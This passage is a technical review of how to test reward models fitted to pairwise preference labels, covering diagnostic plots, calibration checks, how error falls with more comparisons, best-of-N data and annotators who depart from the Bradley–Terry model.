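| Scores 10 too high from −10 to −9 | No visible change | 0.000 | 2.2 | 0.04 | 73% |
| Narrow peak holds 49% | Narrow peak 22% too tall | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.003 | 79% |
| Narrow peak missing | One peak | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.09 | Under 0.001% |
| All score differences doubled | Narrow peak holds 64% | 0.27 | 21 | 0 | 88% |

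### What plots catch

In the third row of the table, a fit that misses 40% of the annotator's density has an EPIC distance of only 0.09, within the range of the successful model in the maze. The log density varies by 79 units across the interval, mostly in the tails, and the missing peak affects only about a seventh of the interval, so the correlation stays at 0.985. If the outputs came from the true density instead, the distance would be 0.86. A researcher who chose the wrong coverage distribution would report a reassuringly low distance, but a density plot would show the missing peak.

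Plots also help when a number is correct but hard to interpret. A KL divergence of 0.016 could mean that the narrow peak holds 49% of the probability or that the broad peak is 0.23 too far to the right, and the plot shows which. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "missed discovery" for the broader danger that an analyst who relies on formal tests misses structure that no test was designed to find.

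They are equally concerned that people read too much into plots, and propose the lineup protocol as a safeguard. An analyst creates 19 plots from data simulated under the hypothesis being tested, hides the real plot among them, and asks someone who has not seen it to pick the odd one out. If the hypothesis is true, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. The probability that three of five independent viewers would pick it by chance is about 0.1%.

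To test the hypothesis that a fitted reward model produced the labels, a researcher would simulate 19 new sets of labels from the model on the same pairs, then plot the share of comparisons won at each position for each simulated set and for the annotator's labels. If viewers could pick out the annotator's plot, the model would be missing a pattern visible in the plot.

Failing to find the real plot is weaker evidence than finding it, because it may only mean that there is too little data. Buja and colleagues illustrate this by hiding a plot of the bank HSBC's daily returns among seven plots of the same returns in shuffled order. They expect readers to struggle with the 259 trading days of 2005, a calm year. The real series stands out over the 2,087 days from 1998 to 2005, because shuffling scatters the bursts of volatility in 1998 and 2001.

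A companion protocol, called the Rorschach, shows viewers simulated plots to measure how often they see structure that isn't there. The equivalent in a recovery test would be to look at a dozen fits to fresh labels before judging the one for publication. This would show how much two curves usually differ when nothing is wrong.

### Repeated runs and growing samples

Repeating the whole test shows how much the result depends on chance. Each repeat needs new pairs, new labels and new starting weights for the network. If only the starting weights change, the repeats show how reliable the training is but not how much the labels happened to favour one peak. Ten repeats are enough to estimate the spread to within about a quarter of its value. Repeats cannot reveal an error that every run shares, such as a wrong noise level.

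A log-log plot of the error against the number of comparisons shows whether the error is still shrinking. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, as it is for the offset between the peaks, the points lie on a straight line with slope −1/2, and sixteen times the data cuts the error to a quarter.

A plateau suggests misspecification or something the data cannot identify, but it can be easy to miss. Suppose a misspecified model adds a permanent error of 0.05 to the offset. At 32,768 comparisons, the typical error would be 0.104 instead of 0.091, still close to the line. At 524,288, it would be 0.055 instead of 0.023, more than twice the value on the line. Single runs are also noisy. Even with sixteen times the data, the larger sample gives the worse estimate about one time in six, so each point on the curve should be an average over repeats.

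All these repeats use the same true density, so they show nothing about other densities. Cognitive modellers also vary the true parameter values. Wilson and Collins simulated a learner choosing between two slot machines, drew new values for its learning rate and inverse temperature 1,000 times, and plotted each recovered value against the true one. Agreement was fairly good overall, but inverse temperature was hard to recover outside a middle range. When it is very high, the learner nearly always picks the option it values most, so a further increase hardly changes its choices.

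A reward model has the same problem when margins are large. The equivalent test would vary the narrow peak's share, its width and the distance between the peaks, and plot recovered values against true ones. Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the values as well as reporting their correlation, because a correlation can be high even if every estimate is too low. They also advise using a range that covers the values found in real data.

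Wilson and Collins also check whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other when the true ones are not. Such a correlation means the fit can offset a change in one parameter with a change in another. An annotator's noise level and the steepness of the log density can offset each other completely. Wilson and Collins add that even a successful recovery is a best case, because the process that generates real behaviour is probably far more complex than any model of it.

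### Whether stated uncertainty can be trusted

Some methods return a range of plausible values along with an estimate. A 90% interval should contain the true value in 90% of repeated tests, a property called coverage. If about 84 to 96 intervals out of 100 contain the true value, that would be consistent with 90% coverage. A much lower count means the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

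One repeat shows very little. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give an example in which the unknown quantity has a prior (its assumed distribution before any data) with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement adds noise of variance 1. The true value is 0 and the measurement happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior, which is the distribution after seeing the data, has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the truth lies 1.5 standard deviations away. A program that wrongly sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24, and the truth is less than half a standard deviation away. Judged by this one test, the faulty program looks better. (The paper prints 0.5 in place of 0.71, which exaggerates the contrast but doesn't affect the argument.)

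Their solution, simulation-based calibration, draws a new true value from the prior for every test. For the share of the narrow peak, it would work as follows.

1. Draw a true share from the prior, for example uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate 2,048 labels from the density with that share.
3. Fit the model and draw 99 plausible shares from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below the true share. This count is the rank.

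If the method is correct, every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely, and a histogram of ranks over many repeats is flat. Ranks pile up in the middle when the posteriors are too wide and at both ends when they are too narrow, while a tilted histogram means that the estimates are biased. Using this check, Talts and colleagues found that a fast approximate method underestimated the slope in a simple linear regression. A more exact method passed the check on the same regression.

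The check requires training many reward models. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 repeats for each bar of the histogram, so even 20 bars would mean training 400 models. It also requires a posterior, whereas ordinary reward-model training returns a single score function. A researcher could train several networks and treat the spread of their scores as a rough posterior, and the check would then show whether that spread was well calibrated. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) also uses the results to correct the intervals.

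A method can produce a flat histogram without learning anything from the data. *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of inference, notes that a method also passes if it ignores the data and returns the prior. In the example, such a method would report that the share could be anything from 0 to 1, and its stated uncertainty would be correct. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) addresses this weakness by ranking quantities that depend on both the data and the parameters.

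Another remedy is to report contraction, which measures how much the data narrowed the prior. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) reports it alongside calibration and the match between true and estimated values. A uniform prior on the share has a standard deviation of 0.29. For a true share of 40%, 2,048 comparisons would reduce that to about 0.09, and 32,768 would reduce it to about 0.02.

According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), Bayesian intervals are generally calibrated only on average over the whole prior, not for any one true value. A method could therefore pass overall and still be overconfident about densities with two peaks. Ranking one parameter at a time also doesn't test how parameters vary together. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, says that tests of the whole posterior can catch wrong correlations that separate rankings miss.

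Even a correct posterior may leave important parameters undetermined. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports flat histograms from 999 simulations of a choice model, even though the data only weakly determined two of its parameters jointly. A reward model that treated the annotator's noise level as unknown would be an extreme case. With a correct posterior, it would pass simulation-based calibration, but no number of comparisons would remove its uncertainty about the noise level.

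## How the error falls as comparisons are added

Pukdee and colleagues measured the error at six sample sizes, so their results show how fast it falls, which the two-peaked test could not do with only one size. Their problem was small enough to work out roughly what accuracy the data allow. The error fell as comparisons were added, but its overall slope on log scales was −0.13, far shallower than the usual −1/2.

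### Sixteen items and six sample sizes

In their 16-item test, every item serves as both a prompt and a possible response, so there are 256 scores to recover. The true scores come from a network with two layers and 32 hidden units, which reduces each item's 128 numbers to eight. A response's score for a given prompt is the cosine similarity of their eight-number lists, or the cosine of the angle between them.

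For each comparison, the simulation picks a prompt at random and draws the loser from a distribution p₋, normally uniform over the 16 items. It draws the winner independently from p₊, which is proportional to e^r · p₋. When A and B appear together, the odds that A is the winner are

p₊(A)p₋(B) / (p₊(B)p₋(A)) = e^(r(A) − r(B)),

which is exactly the Bradley–Terry rule. The data therefore fit the model perfectly, although the simulation contains no annotator who chooses between two responses.

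Pukdee and colleagues trained a network of the same architecture with Adam for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and chose whichever of three learning rates gave the lowest loss on 2,048 further comparisons. The cosine also fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, because every item scores exactly 1 as a response to itself in both the true and fitted models.

The table gives their averages over five seeds, with standard errors for the scores. The slopes are additional calculations, and so is the last column, which is a rough estimate for a model that treats every score as a separate number.

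| Comparisons | Score error (root mean square) | Error in choice probabilities (mean) | Slope since previous row | Score error with separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 ± 0.030 | 0.069 | | |
| 512 | 0.245 ± 0.027 | 0.069 | +0.01 | |
| 2,048 | 0.191 ± 0.010 | 0.054 | −0.18 | 0.48 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 ± 0.012 | 0.043 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.029 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 ± 0.014 | 0.028 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

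The number of comparisons grew 1,024-fold and the score error fell by a factor of 2.5, which gives the overall slope:

ln(0.098/0.242) / ln(1,024) = −0.90/6.93 = −0.13.

If the slope had been −1/2, the error would have fallen 32-fold, to 0.008. With a slope of −0.13, halving the error takes about 200 times as much data.

The two error columns contain almost the same information. If two scores have independent errors of typical size e, their difference is off by about 1.4e, and a choice probability near one half changes by a quarter of that. Averaging absolute values instead of squares multiplies the result by 0.8, so the error in the probabilities should be about 0.28e. This gives 0.068 for the first row and 0.028 for the last, matching the simulation.

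The score error did not fall steadily. It did not improve between 128 and 512 comparisons, fell with an average slope of −0.21 from there to 32,768, and then almost stopped falling over the last fourfold increase. Part of that final stall may be chance, since the error at the largest size was 0.073 in a parallel run with data that violate the model. But a slope of −1/2 would have reduced the error from 0.102 to 0.051 in the last step, and the measured 0.098 is about three standard errors above that.

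### Why the slope is shallow

Pukdee and colleagues do not analyse the slope, so what follows is inference from the design of the test.

A useful benchmark is a model with no network, which treats each score as a separate unknown. Each prompt receives n/16 comparisons, and a comparison between responses with nearly equal scores provides 1/4 of a unit of information about their difference. The usual large-sample formula then gives an average squared error of 480/n per score, used to calculate the table's last column. At 2,048 comparisons this model would have an error of 0.48, while the network's was 0.19. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the network cannot make very large errors even with little data, and its error has less room to fall as comparisons are added.

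At the largest sample, the benchmark's error is 0.06 and the network's is 0.098. The 16 prompts and 120 pairs of responses allow 1,920 distinct comparisons, and at that sample size each has appeared about 64 times. The data evidently contain enough information for an error below 0.098, and the network can represent the truth exactly, so training is most likely the cause of the larger error.

Training for a fixed 200 epochs could affect the error on both the smallest and largest datasets. At a given batch size, the network gets 1,024 times as many weight updates on the largest dataset as on the smallest. With 128 comparisons, it may stop close to where it started, which would explain why the error is flat at first. With 131,072, it gets plenty of updates, but Adam with a constant learning rate can hover around a minimum without settling, or settle in a poor one. A researcher could test this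 by comparing the fitted network's loss on the training data with that of the true scores. If the network's loss is higher, training has stopped short of the best fit.

### What theory predicts

The slope of −1/2 comes from problems with a fixed number of unknowns. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) analyses d items, each with one unknown score. It assumes that the scores lie within a known bound, that the noise level is known, and that the researcher fixes the pairs before seeing any labels. The pairs must also link all the items, directly or through other items.

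Under these assumptions, the squared error of the score differences, averaged over the compared pairs, is of order d/n for n comparisons. This holds whichever pairs the researcher chose, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The scores must be bounded because a response that wins every comparison could otherwise have an arbitrarily high score. Shah and colleagues also prove that noisy numerical ratings follow the same rates as comparisons, apart from constants, even though a comparison yields only one bit.

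The error in the scores themselves depends on which pairs are compared. The total squared error is at most of order d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair appears. λ₂ is zero when the comparisons split the items into unconnected groups, and small when only a few comparisons join the groups. The table applies this bound to 16 responses with nearly equal scores. Its last two columns give the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy, relative to the number needed when all pairs are compared.

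| Pairs compared equally often | λ₂ | Comparisons needed according to the bound | Comparisons actually needed for the same average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 pairs | 0.133 | 1 | 1 |
| One response with each of the other 15 (a star) | 0.067 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Each response with its neighbours in a chain | 0.0026 | 52 | 5.7 |

The bound overestimates the error for the chain because λ₂ reflects the worst possible pattern of errors, which here is a slow drift from one end to the other, and most patterns add less to the total error.

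Estimating a separate score for each item works better when each item appears in many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each chatbot. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model therefore has to use features that different responses share, both to learn from so few comparisons and to score responses it has never seen.

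Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the score is a weighted sum of d known, fixed features. In a language model, these could be the activations just before the output layer. If θ is the list of true weights and θ̂ the fitted one, then with probability 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The subscript Σ means that the error is measured only by the score differences on the compared pairs. The slope is again −1/2, with the number of features replacing the number of items. If the compared pairs never differ in some combination of features, the inequality does not limit the error in that combination.

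That gap matters for a system that always picks the highest-scoring response. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every sample size greater than one, there is a problem in which such a system loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, even though the inequality holds. A response with little data can get the highest score by luck, and the system then picks it. When they lower the scores of such responses to allow for the uncertainty, the loss shrinks at the √(d/n) rate.

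Sun and colleagues let the score be any sufficiently smooth function of a d-dimensional embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Ignoring logarithms and the depth of the network, their bound on the error in score differences shrinks as n^(−κ/2), where

κ = (1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d).

Here β measures the smoothness of the true reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rarely the choice probabilities come close to 0 or 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, the slope is −0.4 for a one-dimensional embedding, −0.17 for eight dimensions and −0.015 for 128. At −0.015, more data would barely reduce the error. For these slopes to hold, the embedding must be fixed in advance, the network must be sparse and grow with the data at a set rate, and training must end close to the lowest possible loss.

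These slopes are guarantees for the hardest smooth functions. Real rewards may depend on only a few directions in the embedding, in which case the error could fall much faster. The theorem also does not explain the slope of −0.13 in the 16-item test, although −0.17 is close to it. That test has only 256 scores to learn, so the slope should eventually reach −1/2 if training finds the best fit.

### Margin and connectivity

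The list and the linear model both need comparisons that cover the differences of interest. Pukdee and colleagues generalise this requirement to any class of score functions, including neural networks. For a score function f, write Δf for the difference between its scores for two responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is

λ = min over f and g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g).

The numerator is the average squared disagreement between two candidate score functions on the compared pairs. The denominator is their disagreement on the test responses, after removing a constant for each prompt. The connectivity λ is zero if two candidates agree on every compared pair but disagree at test time. For a list of m items tested uniformly, λ equals mλ₂. For linear scores, λ is the smallest ratio, over all directions, of the variance of the features in the comparisons to their variance at test time.

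Their bound on the error takes three steps. With n comparisons, the fitted model's average loss on new data is close to the best achievable, within a term that depends on how flexible the class is. The loss is curved, so a nearly minimal loss implies nearly correct score differences on the compared pairs. If scores lie between −B and B, the curvature is at least c = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)). Connectivity then carries the result over to the test pairs:

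E[(Δr̂ − Δr)²] ≤ constant × (1/λ) × (1/c) × (flexibility + M √(log(2/δ)/n)),

where r̂ is the fitted score, r the true one and M the largest possible loss on one comparison. For many classes the flexibility term shrinks as 1/√n. The left side is a squared error, so the guaranteed slope for the error itself is only −1/4, half as steep as the standard rate.

The fitted model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the score difference is smaller than the true margin. Suppose 80% of test pairs have margins of at least 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.02, about what the 16-item test reached at its largest size. Then at most 0.02/0.5² = 8% of pairs have errors of 0.5 or more, so the model orders at least 72% of pairs correctly. The accuracy bound by Pukdee and colleagues is this calculation with the threshold, here 0.5, chosen to give the strongest bound.

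The first test varied the margins by replacing each prompt's true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that no two responses were closer than 2/16 = 0.125. Models trained on the spaced scores ordered more pairs correctly, though the advantage shrank as the sample grew. The advantage was largest among the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest original margins. Spacing the scores evenly across almost the whole range from −1 to 1 probably also raised the average margin, so the test supports a benefit from larger margins in general, not specifically from a larger minimum.

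To vary connectivity, they kept the true scores and made the losers' distribution, p₋, proportional to e^(αr), with α from −16 to 16. Since p₊ is proportional to e^r · p₋, the winners' distribution is proportional to e^((α+1)r). Winners and losers both come mostly from the highest-scoring responses at α = 16 and from the lowest-scoring at α = −16, so most responses rarely appear in either case. The estimated connectivity was 0.006 at α = 16, 0.033 at α = −16 and 3.3 with uniform losers (α = 0). It peaked at 4.0 at α = −0.5, where winners are skewed towards high scores as strongly as losers are towards low ones.

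Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the worst-case definition of connectivity, since the functions that are hard to learn may not include the true one. But that would explain the opposite case, good accuracy despite low connectivity. Poor accuracy despite high connectivity has simpler explanations, such as small margins or too few comparisons. The connectivity estimates may also be too high, because the researchers searched for the minimum by gradient descent, which can miss it.

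In a further test, they multiplied all the true scores by a factor and chose p₋ to maximise connectivity. Choosing p₋ this way improved accuracy when the factor was large, since strong preferences concentrate the winners on a few responses and leave the rest poorly connected. When the factor was small, raising connectivity didn't help because it was already high and the margins were too small to learn.

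### Four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then checked whether the two quantities explain accuracy on real text. They trained a linear reward model on embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They always tested on UltraFeedback, with labels from the Skywork reward model.

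| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but outperforms both safety datasets, possibly because its connectivity is much higher. UltraFeedback does best, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins. This pattern fits the theory, but with only four datasets and two explanatory quantities, many other explanations are possible. UltraFeedback would probably do best anyway, because the test set comes from the same dataset.

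UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set is 0.0009, lower than SHP's, even though this version of the measure equals 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution. This is probably because the measure takes the worst direction in an embedding with thousands of dimensions, and 10,000 pairs leave some directions almost unobserved. The true margins are unknown, so the margins used here come from the fitted models and reflect the training as well as the data.

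### Right order, wrong scores

Large margins make the order of two responses easy to learn but their scores harder to learn. The table gives the number of comparisons between two responses needed to learn their order and the number needed to learn their scores. The order counts as learned when the expected winning rate is two standard errors above one half.

| True margin | Better response wins | Comparisons to settle the order | Comparisons to measure the margin to ±0.1 |
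|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,600 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 15 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 15,000 |

When one response wins 99.3% of the time, a single label will almost certainly show which is better. But reward margins of 5 and 6 differ only in how often the worse response wins, 0.7% or 0.2%, and it takes thousands of labels to tell those rates apart. The error bound by Sun and colleagues also grows for lopsided pairs, because converting errors in probabilities to errors in scores involves dividing by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response wins, and this product is then close to zero. They conclude that comparisons should involve responses with fairly similar rewards. An evaluation that counts correctly ordered pairs would instead favour comparing responses with dissimilar rewards.

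The kind of error that matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the scores selects the same best response. They tested this with simulated annotators whose preferences came from existing reward models. The annotators labeled a comparison correctly with probability σ(bΔ), where Δ is the true margin and b controls the annotator's reliability. Label error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. They used each fitted model to pick the best of 500 responses and scored the pick with the original reward model.

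Across more than 12,000 runs, a plain classifier trained to separate winners from losers generally selected better responses than a Bradley–Terry model, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifier estimates how often a response wins against the responses it was compared with, so its scores need not match the true ones, but they were good enough for selection.

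In the same experiments, the margins were too small when the two responses to a prompt were the middle pair out of ten by true reward, and training often failed to produce a useful model. Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results substantially, but this helped less when the same-prompt pair was the best and worst of the ten.

An outcome density also depends on the scale of the scores, so rising accuracy cannot show that a fitted density is approaching the true one.

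### Choosing the best of N

Developers often build comparisons by generating N responses and pairing the best with either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a reward model learns from such data and how large N should be. Most of its theory uses a simpler version in which the rejected response is a new draw from the same generator.

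With unlimited data, the fitted score in the simpler version is the logarithm of how much more often a response appears as the best of N than as an ordinary draw. If there are many possible responses and F is the share that a given response beats or equals, this is approximately

(N − 1) log F + constant.

The fitted scores put the responses in the correct order but lose the original distances between them, as happens with any annotator whose choices are noiseless. The distances between fitted scores depend instead on the responses' ranks and on N. A response at the 90th percentile scores log 2 = 0.69 higher than one at the 45th when N is 2, and 10.4 higher when N is 16.

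Larger N thus widens the margins, but it also concentrates the winners at the top of the list, which reduces connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues predict that large N helps when comparisons are scarce and small N helps when they are plentiful. In their test on the 16-item problem with 20 seeds, larger N gave higher accuracy at small sample sizes. From 8,192 comparisons on, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

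Connectivity is unlikely to explain the clear crossover here. The rejected response is drawn uniformly, so even poor responses keep appearing. As N grows, the comparisons approach the star in the earlier table, with the best response at its centre, and a star is half as well connected as the full set of pairs. The connectivity theorem allows for this because its upper bound includes a term that does not shrink with N.

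More probably, the labels become too predictable. With N = 8, a dataset of 131,072 comparisons would pair the third- and fourth-worst responses to the same prompt 0.13 times on average, compared with 410 times for N = 2. Both are often compared with the best response, but they lose almost every time, so these comparisons give practically no information about which of the two is better. The error bound accounts for this effect through the curvature c, which falls sharply as the range of scores grows. The target scores for N = 8 also span about 21 units, so if the fitted scores were still cosine similarities, which have a range of 2, the model was misspecified too.

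On real prompts from UltraFeedback, with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Skywork model as judge, larger N again helped when data were scarce, but N = 2 never overtook the larger values. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less there because the test pairs are not uniform. Small N still saved computation. Using 8,192 comparisons with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 with N = 16 and required half as many generated responses.

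Changing the generator can also widen particular margins, because the fitted margin between two responses grows with the share of candidates that fall between them. In a safety test with N = 4 and 512 comparisons, generating more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while generating more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. The important distinction was between harmful and acceptable answers, and the extra low-scoring responses probably fell between them.

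Their advice to use large N when labels are scarce depends on how many comparisons each label takes. They count each choice of the best candidate as one label and write that a knockout tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons to find it, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so an annotator who judged two responses at a time would make 30,720 judgements to produce the 2,048 records with N = 16, compared with 8,192 for the dataset with N = 2.

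## Annotators who do not choose as the model assumes

Most of the simulated annotators so far followed the Bradley–Terry model, so some set of scores could explain their choices exactly. Real annotators may follow another rule. Some departures from the model cause errors in the predicted choices that no number of comparisons can remove. With others, the predictions are perfect, but the density or reward that a researcher derives from the scores is wrong.

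### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues proved that when no scores reproduce the annotators' choice probabilities, fitting to unlimited data gives the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from those probabilities. Statisticians call this model the KL projection onto the Bradley–Terry family.

The derivative of the loss shows what the closest model gets right. Let m(A, B) be the share of comparisons that are between A and B, and P(A, B) the annotator's probability of picking A. At the minimum, every output A satisfies

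Σ m(A, B) · [σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(A, B)] = 0,

where the sum runs over all the other outputs B. The fitted model therefore gives each output the right total number of wins. It can be wrong about every single pair, provided that the errors cancel for each output.

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. The odds around this cycle multiply to (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7, but the Bradley–Terry model requires them to multiply to 1. If the three pairs are equally common, each output wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts 0.5 for every pair, an error of 0.2. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.611 for the true probabilities, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce this gap of 0.082.

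The closest model also depends on which pairs the researcher collects. If half of the comparisons are between A and B and a quarter are between each of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores put A 0.32 above B, with C halfway between. The model ranks A above C, although the annotator picks C over A 70% of the time. If the extra comparisons are between B and C instead, B gets the highest score. With no comparisons between A and C, the model fits its data perfectly but predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, while the annotator picks A only 30% of the time. If the annotator's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, any set of pairs that linked the three outputs would lead to the same scores.

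### Data with cycles built in

To test the theory, Pukdee and colleagues altered the data in their 16-item test. For each prompt they picked up to 20 sets of three responses, a, b and c, and raised the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a slightly above what the scores implied. Each response gained as many wins against one rival as it lost against the other, and every pair appeared as often as before. Since the win totals did not change, the closest Bradley–Terry model still had the original scores. They could therefore measure the error in the fitted scores separately from the error in the choice probabilities.

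| Comparisons | Distance to the target scores (root mean square) | Error in choice probabilities (mean) | The same error when the data obey the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.253 | 0.102 | 0.069 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.092 | 0.054 |
| 8,192 | 0.150 | 0.081 | 0.043 |
| 32,768 | 0.103 | 0.072 | 0.029 |
| 131,072 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.028 |

The distance to the target fell by a factor of 3.5, while the error in the choice probabilities fell by only about a third. The relationship between the two columns is almost perfectly linear, and extending the line to a distance of zero gives an error of about 0.05. This is a rough estimate of the error that would remain with unlimited data, and it accounts for most of the 0.066 measured at the largest size.

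A single small dataset would not have revealed the problem, because an error of 0.102 at 128 comparisons could easily have come from too little data.

The fitted scores were correct because the researchers balanced the cycles. A real annotator's departures from the model may not balance, and they would then change the win totals. The scores would still converge, but to different values that depend partly on the mix of pairs.

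### Different densities from the same labels

An annotator can also obey the Bradley–Terry model while following a different rule from the one the researcher assumes. Dumoulin and colleagues describe a family of such rules. An annotator with outcome density p gives each output a strength

Ω(x) = f(x) · log p(x) + g(x), with f(x) > 0,

and picks A over B with probability σ(Ω(A) − Ω(B)). The function f controls how strongly the density affects choices, and g adds a bonus or penalty that has nothing to do with the density. Setting f = 1 and g = 0 gives the Luce choice rule. A constant f below 1 describes a noisier annotator, and making f the inverse of a text's length gives a length-normalised rule.

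Their Theorem 2 covers a model that is itself a probability distribution, π, and predicts choices using the same f and g as the annotator. The loss is then lowest when π = p. As with the Luce rule, matching every choice probability makes the two strengths equal up to a constant C:

f(x) · log p(x) + g(x) = f(x) · log π(x) + g(x) + C.

The g terms cancel, which leaves p(x) = π(x) · e^(C/f(x)). Both distributions sum to one, so the average of e^(C/f(x)) over outputs drawn from π must be 1. Since f is positive everywhere, e^(C/f(x)) would always be greater than 1 if C were positive and less than 1 if C were negative. Therefore C is zero, and the two distributions are the same.

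The theorem assumes that the researcher knows f and g, and the labels cannot supply them. Take any scores r that reproduce the annotator's choices, and choose any positive f and any g. The formula

log p(x) = (r(x) + C − g(x)) / f(x)

gives a valid density for exactly one value of C, because with a finite number of outputs the total probability rises steadily from zero to infinity as C increases. Every rule in the family thus has its own density that explains the same labels perfectly.

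Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, is a practical example. It defines the score as β · log(π(x)/π_pre(x)), where π_pre is the pretrained model and β weights the penalty for moving away from it. In the notation above, f = β and g = −β · log π_pre. Dumoulin and colleagues note that annotators might follow this rule if they judged only relative improvements, after correcting for the fluency of the pretrained model's outputs. DPO would then recover the annotator's density p*.

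If the annotator follows the Luce rule instead, matching the choice probabilities gives log p* = β · log(π/π_pre) + C. Solving for π gives

π ∝ π_pre · p*^(1/β).

DPO therefore converges to a blend of the pretrained model and a flattened version of the annotator's density. Dumoulin and colleagues tested this with their two-peaked density. They started from a pretrained model with a broad bell-curve density (mean 0, standard deviation 5) and trained it on a Luce annotator's choices with β set to 1, 4 and 16. In their plots, the trained densities agree with the formula. The table shows the probability within the narrow peak, between −3 and −2, calculated from the formula.

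| Density | Probability between −3 and −2 | Predicted chance that −2.5 beats 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 38% | 73% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 39% | 73% |
| DPO, β = 4 | 18% | 73% |
| DPO, β = 16 | 11% | 73% |
| Pretrained model | 7% | 50% |

The three DPO models predict every choice equally well, so they would have the same loss on held-out labels. Dumoulin and colleagues advise practitioners to suspect their assumptions about annotators if a model fails to learn from the preferences, but none of these models fails by any measure based on the labels.

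A developer who wants to blend π_pre and p* can set f = 1/α and g = (1 − 1/α) · log π_pre. If the annotator follows the Luce rule, this produces a weighted geometric mean of the two densities, π_pre^(1−α) · p*^α, where α is the weight on p*.

### Annotators without noise

A noiseless annotator's labels give only the order of the outputs, but training produces scores with definite distances between them. If the annotator always prefers A to B, the loss on that pair is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is 0.31 at d = 1, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10, and it keeps falling as d grows. The KL divergence approaches zero without reaching it, so no Bradley–Terry model is closest to the annotator's choices.

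The size of the leads therefore reflects the training procedure. With a separate score for each output and plain gradient descent, each step increases a large lead d by an amount proportional to e^(−d), so the lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it. A penalty on large weights stops the growth, but the size of the lead then depends on the strength of the penalty.

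Kaufmann and colleagues note that score differences could also grow without limit when annotators are noisy, because each comparison usually has only one label. They say that built-in tendencies, such as the smoothness of neural networks, prevent this.

Knowing how an annotator ranks outcomes may not be enough even to choose the best action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. A noiseless annotator who compares outcomes prefers the prize to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action averages −0.5 with a prize of 9 and +0.5 with a prize of 11, so even unlimited labels from this annotator would not show which action is better.

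A noisy annotator's mistakes would distinguish the two cases, but only after many thousands of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator would pick the safe result over a prize of 9 about once in 8,000 comparisons, and over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000.

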